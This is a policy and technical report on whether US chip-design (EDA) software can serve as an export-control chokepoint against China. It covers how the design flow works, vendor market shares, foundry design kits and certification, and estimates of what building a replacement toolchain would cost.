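# Chip design software as an export-control chokepoint: how hard it is to copy and whether to control it

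## What chip design software does and why governments want to control it

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design computer chips, check the designs and prepare them for manufacture. An engineer writes a description of what a chip should do, and the software turns it, over many steps, into a drawing that a chip factory can work from. Three companies sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, a US-based business of the German group Siemens. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of some of it, with the restrictions aimed mostly at China.

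Engineers designed early chips without software. In the 1960s and 1970s, they sketched layouts on graph paper, and technicians cut them out of red film with craft knives, layer by layer (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). Intel made its 8080 processor this way, and one slip of the blade could ruin weeks of work. Software was adopted gradually. In 1971 a firm called Calma sold Intel a system for drawing layouts on a minicomputer, and in 1987 Synopsys released the first commercial program that turned a written description of a circuit into logic gates.

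### One small circuit, from code to layout

The steps are easiest to follow on a small circuit. A slide in a university course, *Lecture 1 Introduction* (2025), shows one with a clock, an input called ENABLE, and a single stored bit called TOGGLE. At each tick of the clock, TOGGLE flips if ENABLE is 1 and stays the same if ENABLE is 0.

That takes about half a dozen lines of code, which don't yet specify any transistors. Engineers call this register-transfer level (RTL) code because it describes which values the chip stores and how they change from one clock tick to the next.

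Designers have to check that the code is right. With two bits, there are only four cases, which are easy to check by hand. If ENABLE and TOGGLE are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the new TOGGLE is 0, 1, 1 and 0. But every extra bit doubles the number of cases. At 100 bits there are about 10³⁰, and a real chip stores many millions of bits. So instead of checking every case, designers use simulation programs to run tens of thousands of test cases and other programs to prove selected properties mathematically. Wong and colleagues estimate that this checking takes up to 70 percent of the effort in a chip project.

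The four results above form the truth table of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The circuit therefore needs one XOR gate and one flip-flop, a cell that stores a bit and updates it at each tick. Logic synthesis software finds such solutions and builds the circuit from a standard-cell library, a catalogue of ready-made gates for one factory process. An engineer could choose two cells by hand, but the library for the 2 nm process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has tens of thousands of cells, with most gates in several strengths. A stronger gate can drive more inputs but leaks more power. Each choice also changes the timing of the gates around it, so nobody can make these choices by hand for millions of gates.

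Next, the two cells need positions on the chip, wires from the XOR gate to the flip-flop and back, and connections to clock and power. Place-and-route software does this for a whole chip, with wires on ten to nineteen layers of metal. This takes dozens of rounds over two to three months, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), because moving a cell to relieve crowding in one spot tends to lengthen a wire elsewhere.

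Wires matter because signals take time. When the clock ticks, the new bit has to leave the flip-flop, pass through the XOR gate and along the wires, and settle back at the flip-flop's input before the next tick:

*t*(flip-flop) + *t*(XOR) + *t*(wires) + *t*(settling) ≤ *T*

Here *T* is the time between ticks, which is 0.2 billionths of a second for a 5 GHz clock. A separate check covers signals that arrive too early. The toggle needs only one such sum, but a full chip has a huge number of paths, and the slowest one sets the speed of the clock. The software must also repeat the sums for different combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation, and a 3 nm design needs 20 to 30 or more of these combinations.

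The layout must then follow the factory's geometric rules, such as how thin a wire may be and how close two shapes may lie. Kundojjala and colleagues count over 25,000 rules at 3 nm. One program checks the layout against these rules. Another extracts the circuit from the finished layout to check that it is still one XOR gate and one flip-flop, with the right connections. Engineers call these last checks sign-off.

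The designer's final product is a file in a format called GDSII, which Calma introduced in 1978. The file lists the shapes on every layer of the chip. The factory uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing the chip.

The toggle takes about thirty transistors. AMD's MI455X, a 2026 AI chip, has 320 billion transistors, enough for roughly ten billion toggles. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that one failed attempt at a chip on the most advanced processes costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months.

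### Who hands what to whom

Four kinds of company take part. One is the chip designer, which owns the product. Nvidia and AMD design chips but have no factories, while Intel designs chips and also manufactures them. Companies better known for other products now design chips too, and Cadence attributes 45 percent of demand for EDA software to these "systems companies".

The software vendor rents its tools to the designer, now mostly for a fixed term with updates included, so a customer who stops paying loses access. The supplier of semiconductor IP licenses pre-designed circuit blocks, such as a processor core from the British firm Arm or a USB controller. These blocks save designers a lot of work. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL code in most large chips is new, and that the rest comes from earlier designs or IP suppliers.

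The fourth party is the foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC is the best known. The foundry gives designers and software vendors a confidential description of its manufacturing process, called a process design kit, and makes chips from the designers' GDSII files. It also decides which sign-off tools it will accept.

In practice the roles overlap. Synopsys and Cadence are also large sellers of IP, which is one reason market figures for this industry are so confusing.

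### How big the market is, and who has it

Kundojjala and colleagues put 2025 revenue at $8 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence and an estimated $2.2–2.5 billion for Siemens EDA, in a market of about $18 billion, which gives the three companies a combined share of over 85 percent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by Reinsch and Junusova (2025) for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives their share as about 70 percent on one page and about 75 percent on another.

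These numbers are closer than they look because the higher one includes IP, engineering simulation and emulation hardware (specialized machines that imitate a chip before it is built). Much of the simulation revenue came with Ansys, which Synopsys bought in July 2025 and which Reinsch and Junusova still list among the other companies. So part of the higher share comes from a merger, not from customers changing tools.

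The total varies as well. ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the industry's own count, which covers EDA, semiconductor IP and design services and rests on figures that companies submit in confidence. The quarterly totals from the ESD Alliance add up to $21.2 billion for 2025. Divide the same three companies' revenue by that and their share drops to about 74 percent. IP is the likely culprit, since Arm had 40 percent of the IP market in 2020 and is not one of the three. The breakdown for the second quarter of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* (2026), gives an idea of how much depends on it:

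| Category | Revenue, Q2 2026 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor IP | 2,199.0 | 39% |
| Computer-aided engineering (mainly logic design and simulation) | 2,077.6 | 36% |
| Physical design and verification of chips | 818.3 | 14% |
| Circuit boards and multi-chip modules | 364.2 | 6% |
| Services | 251.7 | 4% |
| Total | 5,710.8 | |

For export controls, market share for each type of tool probably matters more than overall share, because a customer who loses a timing analyser can't replace it with a simulator. The market is more concentrated within these categories than it is overall. For chips at 7 nm and below, Kundojjala and colleagues put Synopsys's share at 84–85 percent of logic synthesis and over 90 percent of final timing checks, and Siemens's share at over 85 percent of geometric checks. No company outside the three has more than 5 percent of any core category.

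The three have lost market share in China. Reinsch and Junusova variously give their combined share there as nearly 70 percent, over 80 percent and, citing the Shanghai consultancy ICwise, about 80 percent in 2023, without reconciling the figures. They consistently put it at around 90 percent a few years earlier, so a fall to between 70 and 80 percent seems the safest reading. China is an important but not dominant market for the vendors. Excluding Ansys, it supplied 12 percent of Synopsys's revenue in fiscal 2025, down from 16 percent the year before.

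EDA revenue is tiny next to chip sales. The ESD Alliance's last four quarterly totals, up to June 2026, add up to $22.5 billion. Chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 24.1 percent on the quarter before, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). That implies second-quarter chip sales of about $417 billion. EDA revenue in that quarter was equal to 1.4 percent of this with IP and 0.8 percent without. The figure without IP had been roughly 2 percent for two decades, according to Kleinhans's *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (2022). EDA revenue grew by 12.2 percent over the year, but chip sales grew much faster. The forecast for 2026 chip sales was most recently raised to $1.8 trillion, mainly because of memory for AI data centres, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook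 to $1.8 Trillion* (2026).

### Why governments took an interest

Chip design software is a small industry on which a very large one depends, which makes it an obvious place for governments to apply pressure. In the United States, export controls are run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and exporters may need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, often even with items they could freely sell to other buyers in the same country. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, 136 of them Chinese, including Empyrean, a leading Chinese maker of design software.

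The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) added design software to the list of controlled items. The rule covers software for chips with a new transistor structure, GAAFET, which manufacturers need at about 3 nm and below. BIS justified the rule on military grounds, saying that such chips are faster, use less energy and withstand radiation better, which is useful in defence satellites. Some politicians wanted to go much further. Kleinhans cites a letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul as an example of the view that vendors should need a licence for any sale of EDA software to China.

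AI has since made these tools more important. Engineers at Nvidia and AMD use them to design the chips that train and run AI models, and Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA each need a full set of them too. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 it also targeted rented computing power with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which aims to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in data centres abroad. A country that can neither buy nor rent such chips can still design its own, but it needs EDA software to do so.

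A chip designer also needs a foundry to make its chips, and the November rule affects that step too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries now have fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the controls. The US can therefore apply controls when the GDSII file reaches the foundry, whatever software produced it. This raises the question of whether the US gains much by controlling the software too.

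### Four questions for a would-be chokepoint

People in this debate often call EDA a chokepoint, meaning an input that others need, that few can supply, and that nobody can replace within the time that matters. Kleinhans describes the perfect chokepoint as an indispensable product with very few suppliers and high barriers to entry. His model case is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes it, and ASML and its 5,000 suppliers needed most of two decades to develop it. A government has to add a fourth, practical condition, that it can enforce the control. This report assesses design software against these four conditions.

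Designing an advanced chip certainly requires some complete set of software tools. Wong and colleagues say hand design stopped being possible in the mid-1980s, and their companion piece says it was at the 65 nm generation, some twenty years later, but both dates are long past. It is harder to say whether designers need these particular tools, rather than some other set, and for which chips. Designing a washing machine controller requires much less from the software than designing an AI accelerator does.

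Market shares show that chip design software has few suppliers, and the evidence is stronger for individual tools than for the industry as a whole. All three big vendors are based in the United States, although one has a German owner, and this helps Washington control exports.

Experts disagree about how long China would take to replace this software. Software needs no mirrors or lasers from specialist suppliers, so it should be easier to copy than a lithography machine, but it has to match each foundry's process very closely. In 2022 Kleinhans thought Chinese alternatives for single design steps were highly likely in the short to medium term, but a Chinese rival for the entire flow was highly unlikely before the end of the decade. Reinsch and Junusova argue that the controls themselves push China to build replacements. (Funders of their report include the ESD Alliance, the software vendors'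 association, though that is no reason to dismiss the argument.) *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. A government considering controls therefore needs to estimate how many years they would gain and decide how to use that time.

Export controls may be harder to enforce on chip design software than on lithography machines, because software can be downloaded, while a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to keep it running. After the 2022 rule, according to Reinsch and Junusova, many Chinese customers who already had the software could keep using it but got no more updates or technical support. Losing updates and support hurts a designer moving to a new manufacturing process much more than one staying on an old process.

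## How to take the toolchain apart: tools, libraries and the links between them

A full design flow consists of separate programs, or modules, that pass files to one another. Vendors sell many of them separately, and designers mix them. For instance, a designer might lay out a chip with Cadence's software and check the layout with Siemens's. The Bureau of Industry and Security took account of this in its 2022 rule, which covers a qualifying tool whether or not it comes with a foundry's process files. Because the modules are separate, a country that wants to replace the American software can start with one. But most modules are of little use without measurements and rules from a foundry, and a module that works well alone can still ruin a chip when used with the others.

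### The modules in order

A digital chip goes through roughly these steps:

| Module | Input | Output | Core method | Foundry or library data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and formal verification | RTL code, test cases, properties to prove | Failed tests, proofs, counterexamples | Replay signal changes in time order; search for a violation by logic | None while the design is still RTL |
| Logic synthesis | RTL code, timing targets | Netlist (a list of gates and their connections) | Simplify the logic, then cover it with library cells | Delay, power and area of each cell |
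| Placement | Netlist, chip outline | Position of every cell | Shorten the estimated wires, then remove overlaps | Cell outlines and pin positions |
| Clock-tree building | Placed cells | A branching network that carries the clock | Join flip-flops into branches with equal delay | Delays of buffer cells |
| Routing | Placed cells and clock tree | Exact path of every wire | Search for short paths, first coarsely and then in detail | Width and spacing rules for each metal layer |
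| Extraction | Routed layout | Resistance and capacitance of every wire | Look up similar shapes in a precomputed table | Thickness and materials of each layer |
| Timing and power analysis | Netlist, extracted wires, timing targets | Time to spare on each path, power use | Add up delays from gate to gate | Cell tables for each voltage and temperature |
| Design-rule checking | Finished layout | List of violations | Measure widths, gaps and overlaps of shapes | The foundry's rule file |

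A simulator keeps a queue of signal changes sorted by time and recalculates only the logic whose inputs have changed. Formal verification software turns a question such as "can two parts of the chip ever write to the same memory at once?" into a logical formula. A solver then proves that this can't happen or finds inputs that make it happen. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (2024) puts both methods before synthesis and adds a formal check after it to prove that the gates still do what the code did. Work on RTL code doesn't depend on a foundry, so the developer of a new simulator can test it without a foundry's help.

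Logic synthesis starts by translating the code into a generic circuit. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes a common form of this circuit that contains only AND gates and inverters. The XOR gate in the toggle circuit from the previous section becomes three ANDs with some inverters around them. The software then replaces small clusters of gates with more efficient ones that compute the same functions. In *Insights from Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2024) used a precomputed catalogue of good structures for functions of up to six inputs, so their program only had to look up each cluster. Finally, the software picks real cells from the library, which turns the toggle's ANDs and inverters back into a single XOR.

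Placement software positions the big blocks first, such as memories and clock generators, and then the ordinary cells, as *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) explains. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all, so the software quickly estimates each wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest box around all the pins the wire must connect. It reduces the total of these estimates while pushing crowded cells apart. It lets cells overlap at first and later moves each one to a legal position.

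The clock signal has to reach all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment. Clock-tree software groups nearby flip-flops, joins the groups into branches and adds buffers, which are cells that repeat a signal, until the delays match. If the clock still reaches one flip-flop 5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) too early, signals on every path that ends there have 5 picoseconds less time to arrive.

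Routing happens in two passes. A global router divides the chip into coarse tiles and plans which tiles and metal layers each wire will cross. A detailed router then finds the exact tracks. Spacing rules and crowding around pins take full effect only in this second pass, so wires often take detours that the global router didn't plan.

Extraction is the least familiar step and matters most for the example below. Neighbouring wires hold electric charge, which slows signals down, and the software has to calculate this effect (capacitance) from the wires' shapes. The accurate method is to solve the equations for the electric field around the wires. *CapBench* (Rodriguez, Huang and Yu, 2026) reports how long this took on windows of a 7 nm layout, each 0.75 micrometres across. The reference program took 3.56 hours per window, and a faster one that uses random walks took about 12 seconds. A square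 centimetre holds about 178 million such windows, so even the faster program would need nearly 70 years to process them one by one. Full-chip extractors therefore compare each piece of the layout with a table of precomputed patterns. Somebody has to prepare that table for every process, and its quality limits the extractor's accuracy.

Timing analysis software reads gate delays from tables:

*D* = *f*(*τ*, *C*)

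*D* is the delay of a gate, *τ* is the time its input takes to switch, and *C* is the capacitance it drives. The software interpolates between table entries when needed. It passes the latest arrival time from gate to gate, so it doesn't have to list every path. Power analysis uses the same netlist and wire data, plus an estimate of how often each signal switches.

The last programs check that the layout follows the foundry's rules and matches the original netlist. The second check is called layout versus schematic. According to Siemens' *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment* (2025), a full sign-off run takes hours to days, so designers first check a subset of the rules, which takes minutes.

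### How engineers measure a cell library

The numbers in a standard-cell library come from circuit simulation with a SPICE program, which calculates the voltages and currents in every transistor over time. In *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization*, Novkin and Amrouch (2026) simulated a small library of 71 cells in an open-source 3 nm process. They tested each cell's switching with seven input speeds and seven output loads, which gives a table of 49 entries. With 49 entries for each of 1,701 circuit files, which include the wires inside the cells, there were about 83,000 combinations. A commercial library has many more cells, and the whole set of simulations has to be repeated for each combination of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation.

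Flip-flops take longest because their setup time, the time for which data must be stable before the clock ticks, requires a search. The software moves the data signal closer to the tick until the flip-flop responds more slowly than normal, typically by 10 percent. The usual method repeatedly halves the search interval and needs 15 to 20 simulations to find one setup time. *SetupKit* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with a new one on an industrial 22 nm library with 16 combinations of conditions. The standard method took 720 days on one processor core, and the new one took 290.

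The 720 days of computing on one core would take about a week on a hundred cores, so computing time isn't a serious obstacle. The transistor model is scarcer. The industry-standard model, BSIM, has hundreds of parameters. Someone has to fit them to measurements of real transistors, and only the foundry can easily take those measurements. Novkin and Amrouch replaced the model's equations with small neural networks, which made library measurement up to eight times faster, with an average delay error of 0.06 percent. But they trained the networks on output from BSIM, so their method still requires a good transistor model. A newcomer can write a program that measures cells, but needs the foundry to produce a library that people can trust.

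### What a process design kit contains

A process design kit (PDK) collects the foundry's data. A published example is ASAP7, an academic 7 nm kit from Arizona State University and Arm. According to SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs*, it contains a manual of design rules, transistor models, technology files for placement and routing, cell libraries, and rule files for checking and extraction. ASAP7 is free and no factory can make chips from it, yet it still has files for particular products from all three big vendors: Synopsys's simulator HSPICE, Cadence's layout editor Virtuoso and Siemens's checker Calibre.

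Some real foundries also publish their process design kits (PDKs). SkyWater, an American foundry, offers one for its 130 nm process, with support files for both open-source and commercial tools. But foundries usually release PDKs only under strict non-disclosure agreements, as SkillSurf's *Introduction to the PDKs* notes.

TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it has provided customers with more than 58,000 technology files and around 4,000 PDKs, for processes from 500 nm down to its coming A16 generation. In 2022 it had counted 43,000 files and 2,900 PDKs, so the number of files has grown by about 5,000 a year. A vendor of new tools doesn't need all of these files and PDKs, but its customers need the ones for their process, in a form that the new tools can read.

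### Why a rule file fits only one checker

A foundry can write a design rule in plain English, such as "keep these two metal layers at least half a micrometre apart", but the checker needs it as code, which for Calibre means a proprietary language called SVRF. In *An AST-guided LLM Approach for SVRF Code Synthesis*, Abdelmalak, Elsayed and colleagues at Siemens (2025) tried to get language models to write SVRF. Three small models scored zero before training on the language, and the best of them reached 63 percent after training on 593 examples. Much larger models are available now, so that score is a poor guide to what AI could do today. The lack of public examples may be the more lasting problem, since foundries show their rule files only to a limited group of specialists.

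An article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, written from the viewpoint of Calibre's vendor when 14 nm was in development, explains how foundries come to depend on one checker. To develop a process, engineers repeatedly draw test layouts, run the checker, make the chips, study the failures and change the rules. Each new generation brings 20 to 30 percent more checks, and at 25 percent the number triples in five generations. Doing all this in several rule languages at once would delay the process, so the foundry picks one checker, and by the end of development a layout counts as correct if that checker accepts it with the foundry's rule file.

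Siemens's *Design rule checking* claims that all major foundries use Calibre in this role and that the resulting files are the benchmark for approving rival checkers. Siemens sells Calibre, but the claim fits with its dominance in geometric checks. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) cites a figure from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that over 90 percent of chip designers in China use Calibre. Many of them presumably use other vendors' tools for the rest of their work.

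Silvaco (2022), which sells a rival checker, warns its customers that they can't translate SVRF files into its own language just by swapping keywords, because SVRF allows commands in any order while Silvaco's language doesn't, and each has functions that the other lacks. Cadence's checker can read Calibre files if the foundry hasn't encrypted them, according to *PVS using calibre DRC or LVS rulefiles?*, an old post by tyanata on Cadence's user forum.

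TSMC, Synopsys and Mentor (now Siemens EDA) tried to fix this by designing a common rule format, which the industry body Si2 developed into the OpenDFM standard. The Electronic Design article predicted that adoption would be slow because each vendor had built its language around its own geometry engine. The author had an obvious interest in that prediction, but the Calibre files in ASAP7, which its makers released as open source in 2021, suggest that it was roughly right.

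### IP blocks that fit one process

Semiconductor IP comes as soft or hard blocks. A soft block is RTL code, which a customer can synthesise for any process. A hard block is a finished layout, so it works only on the process its designers drew it for. Fast connections to memory and other chips are often hard blocks, because their analogue circuits depend on exactly how the transistors behave.

This is why Synopsys (2026) announces such blocks process by process. Its list of first working chips on TSMC's N5, N3P and N2P processes includes blocks for PCIe 7.0, which links a processor to other devices, and for HBM4, the stacked memory that AI chips use. Synopsys also sells memories and cell libraries for N3P and N2P. To move an analogue block to another process, designers conventionally redo and recheck each step by hand, which TSMC calls tedious.

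A designer who loses Synopsys as a supplier can therefore lose the blocks as well as the software. Even with a perfect copy of the software, someone would still have to design and test each block on the right process.

### The file formats that let a new tool in

Most results travel between modules in formats that any developer can support. These are the main ones, with what each would hold for the toggle circuit:

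| Format | Contents | For the toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Verilog | RTL code, and later the netlist | The flipping rule, and later one XOR gate joined to one flip-flop |
| SDC | Timing targets | The clock period |
| Liberty | Function, delay and power of each library cell | Tables for the XOR gate and the flip-flop |
| LEF | Cell outlines, pin positions and basic rules for the metal layers | Two rectangles with pins |
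| DEF | Positions of cells and routes of wires in this design | Coordinates of the two cells and the wires between them |
| SPEF | Resistance and capacitance of each wire | Values for the wires to and from the XOR gate |
| GDSII | Every shape on every layer | The finished drawing |

A developer can use these formats to replace one step without changing the others. *ParaGate* (2025), for example, presents a machine-learning program that predicts wire capacitances before a layout exists. The program writes its predictions to a SPEF file, which ordinary timing and power tools read as if it came from an extractor. Li, Tao and colleagues (2023) built *iEDA*, a Chinese open-source toolkit for the middle of the flow, from netlist to GDSII. To design real chips, they put someone else's synthesis program in front of it and used commercial tools for sign-off.

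Design rules are missing from the table. LEF covers the basic ones that a router needs, but the full set is written in each checker's own language. A new placement tool therefore needs much less help from the foundry to join the toolchain than a new checker does.

### What the files leave out

Two tools can read the same files and still give different results. Exact wire lengths aren't known before routing, so synthesis, placement and clock-tree software all work with estimates. Chhabria, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency*, compared such estimates with values for the final wires. For one wire that had to go around two memory blocks, resistance was 72 percent above the estimate made after global routing, and delay was off by 199 percent.

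They also tested how much better the chips would be if the software had the final wire values early. After global routing, tools strengthen some gates and add buffers to speed up slow paths. The researchers ran this step once with the usual estimates and once with the true values. In the best case, the true values cut the worst path's shortfall from 480 to 240 ps. The gain was smaller in most other designs, and in at least two the result got slightly worse. Accurate wire data therefore usually helps the tools work on the right paths.

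Engineers cannot measure the error once and apply the same correction to every flow and design. When Chhabria and colleagues fitted a straight line between estimated and final delays, the line differed between an open-source flow and a commercial one, and between designs within the same flow. The commercial flow had smaller errors because its detailed router followed the global plan more closely. This kind of agreement comes from tuning modules together, often with the foundry's participation. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that Cadence's work with TSMC includes placement and routing rules that bring results before and after routing closer together.

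The tools also need a common data model, a shared record of the design in the computer's memory. A placer may need to check the effect on timing each time it moves a group of cells, and it can't write out a set of files for every check. Modules in one vendor's suite can read the same record, but work is lost when a design moves between vendors. Chhabria and colleagues note that when a netlist goes from one vendor's synthesis tool to another's place-and-route tool, modern flows strip out the buffers that the first tool added, and the second tool adds its own.

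Mistakes in the links between tools can be hard to notice. Sauter and colleagues found that the open-source synthesis program Yosys was failing to pass two settings to its optimiser. The optimiser then ignored all the delays in the Liberty file and treated every gate as equally slow. The netlist it produced still worked but was worse as a result.

### Certification, one process at a time

Foundries deal with part of this problem by certifying tools. Siemens' *Solido and AI-powered EDA* (2026) says a TSMC certificate means that a tool's results match real silicon on a given process. It also says TSMC validated the tool against TSMC's own physical models, which is probably the more exact description. If so, a certified simulator agrees with those models, and customers rely on TSMC for the models' accuracy.

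Each certificate covers one category of tool on one process. As of April 2026, TSMC's programme covers four recent processes, with 13 categories for A14 and 14 each for A16, N2P and N3C. The categories include placement and routing, library measurement, timing, extraction and design-rule checking. A vendor that wants to cover every category needs 55 approvals for these four processes, and has to start again with the next process. TSMC names Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys as its main partners for this full range. It also publishes reference flows, which are recommended ways to combine certified tools.

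Smaller vendors can still take part. TSMC's alliance of EDA partners gives its 13 members access to technical information so that they can validate their tools. One member is Primarius, which TrendForce lists among China's own EDA firms. A Chinese specialist can therefore get this access, though membership doesn't mean its tools are certified for the newest process.

A new vendor may struggle most at the start, because it needs the PDK to make its tool accurate and an accurate tool to win customers. One commenter in Hanson's *The EDA War, Whole New Battlegrounds*, an industry forum thread, thinks a newcomer needs the backing of one of TSMC's top customers to get a TSMC PDK. This is only one forum user's opinion, but it fits with how closely foundries guard PDKs. A Chinese vendor can instead work with a Chinese foundry that also needs the tools.

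### How one weak module spoils the result

Suppose a chip has a clock period of 500 ps, which means it runs at 2 GHz. On one path, the first register takes 40 ps to release its bit, the logic takes 300 ps, the wires take 110 ps, and the receiving register needs 30 ps of setup time:

40 + 300 + 110 + 30 = 480 ps

The timing tool reports 20 ps to spare. But suppose the extractor has underestimated the wires, and their true delay is 20 percent higher, or 132 ps:

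40 + 300 + 132 + 30 = 502 ps

The signal now arrives 2 ps too late. Any error above about 18 percent would have been enough.

None of the other modules catches this. The timing tool adds up the delays correctly, and a better one would get the same answer from the same SPEF file. The design passes simulation and formal verification because its logic is right, and it passes design-rule checking because its shapes are legal. The optimiser might even make things worse by using the apparent 20 ps of slack to swap in weaker gates and save power. The foundry then makes exactly what the designer sent, and the chip fails at its intended speed.

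An error of 20 percent is plausible. Rodriguez and colleagues tested OpenRCX, an open-source extractor, with the rule files that come with it, and found an average error in total capacitance of close to 20 percent on both a 130 nm and a 45 nm process. They add that calibration may reduce this. The effect on delay is harder to estimate. The extractor will overestimate capacitance on some wires and underestimate it on others, and these errors partly cancel along a path. But gate delay also depends on capacitance, so an underestimate makes the logic look too fast as well. If the 300 ps of logic is really 1 percent slower, the path loses another 3 ps.

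If one path misses by 2 ps, the owner could run the clock at 502 ps and lose 0.4 percent of the speed. But the chip's slowest path sets the clock, and among millions of wires some will be much further off than the average. Signals that arrive too early are a worse problem, because slowing the clock doesn't help. The same clock tick sends out the new data and tells the register to store the old data, so the new data can still arrive before the old data is safely stored.

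Designers who know that their extractor is poor can leave a margin. On this path, allowing for a 20 percent error takes 22 ps, or 4.4 percent of the clock period. The margin would mean a slower chip or bigger gates that use more power, and it would apply even to paths where the extractor was accurate.

A weak placer's mistakes are easier to catch. If bad placement makes the wires longer and their delay rises to 132 ps, the path misses its timing target by the same 2 ps, but a good extractor measures the longer wires, the timing tool reports the problem, and engineers can fix it before manufacture. The result is a slower or larger chip, or weeks of extra work, rather than the unusable chip that poor extraction can produce. That may be why Li and colleagues trusted their own placer and router but still used commercial tools for sign-off.

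### Why one module is easier to replace than all of them

Modularity greatly helps newcomers. A small team can pick one step, support the standard formats and ask customers to try its tool alongside the old one. If the results are bad, customers can return to the old tool with little lost. Developers can also use existing tools to test their own, for example by running a new extractor and a trusted one on the same layout overnight and checking every wire where the results differ.

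Each trusted tool that engineers lose leaves them with less to test new ones against. If all the modules are new and a chip comes back too slow, the fault could be in the transistor models, the cell library, the extractor or the timing tool, and engineers have no reliable program to narrow it down. They have to make test chips and measure them, which takes months each time. Many teams can write the modules in parallel, but they can't tune the links between modules until the modules exist, and much of the tuning must be redone for each new manufacturing process.

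How long that takes depends heavily on the process. At an old node, the rules change little, the foundry has years of measurements, and designers can still check results against older copies of Western tools. At a new node, the rules are still changing, and a designer who has lost access to updates may have no trusted tool to check against. The case for a chokepoint is therefore much stronger for a full flow at the newest nodes than for design software in general.

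Modularity also means that losing one tool can stop a design flow even when all the others still work. If a foundry accepts only designs checked with Calibre, a designer without it can't complete the last step. But if a government withholds only one tool, the other side has only that tool to replace, and can test the replacement against the trusted tools it still has.

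## How to estimate what a replacement would cost and how long it would take

An analyst can estimate the cost from what the existing vendors spend on research, or from the modules and links that someone would have to build. The two methods rely on different guesses, so comparing their results gives some idea of how far off they might be.

### Working down from the vendors' spending

Synopsys spent $2.48 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025 and Cadence spent $1.77 billion, according to edgar.tools' compilations of their filings, *SYNOPSYS INC* and *CADENCE DESIGN SYSTEMS INC*. Only an estimate is available for Siemens EDA, which Kundojjala and colleagues think spends 25–28 percent of its revenue on research, or $0.55–0.70 billion. That puts the three companies' combined spending at about $4.9 billion a year.

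Much of that money is spent on things that a copier of chip design software doesn't need. Synopsys doesn't publish research spending by product, so the simplest assumption is that each product's share of research spending matches its share of revenue. Total revenue was $7.05 billion. Synopsys' *Segment Disclosure* attributes $1.75 billion of it to IP, and Futurum's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* attributes another $0.8 billion to Ansys, whose simulation products are mostly not for chips. Emulation hardware brought in perhaps $0.56 billion, if Synopsys has 35–40 percent of a $1.5 billion market, as Kundojjala and colleagues estimate. The remaining 56 percent of revenue corresponds, on this assumption, to about $1.4 billion of research spending.

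Fiscal 2024 is a useful check because Synopsys didn't yet own Ansys. The same calculation for that year gives $1.2 billion. IP made up 31 percent of both revenue and segment costs in 2024, which fits the assumption. In 2025, IP made up 25 percent of revenue but 30 percent of costs, so the $1.4 billion estimate may be a little high.

Cadence's chip design software is harder to separate from its other businesses. Kundojjala and colleagues put Cadence's IP revenue above $0.7 billion and its systems business, which includes circuit-board and airflow software, above $1.5 billion. They seem to count emulation hardware in the systems business, whereas Cadence's *Form 10-K* lists it under chip design. Depending on where the hardware is counted, chip design software accounts for between 42 and 58 percent of Cadence's revenue. A proportional share of its research spending would be $0.75–1.0 billion.

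Anyone copying this software needs only one router, so a single vendor's spending is a better guide to the cost than all three vendors' combined. Synopsys's $1.4 billion is a suitable figure because its software covers the whole design flow.

The staff numbers also need to be narrowed to people who write chip design software. Synopsys' *Form 10-K* lists about 28,000 employees, roughly 75 percent of them engineers, after growth of about 40 percent in one year, mostly from acquiring Ansys. That implies about 20,000 employees before the merger, perhaps 15,000 of them engineers. Removing a proportional share for IP and hardware leaves about 9,000 engineers, many of whom help customers instead of writing software.

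The next step is to decide how many years of this work a copy must repeat. Synopsys's revenue grew by about 11 percent a year from 2012 to 2025. If research spending has always grown at that rate, the total of all past spending is a geometric series:

*R* × (1 + *g*) / *g* = $1.4 billion × 1.11 / 0.11 ≈ $14 billion

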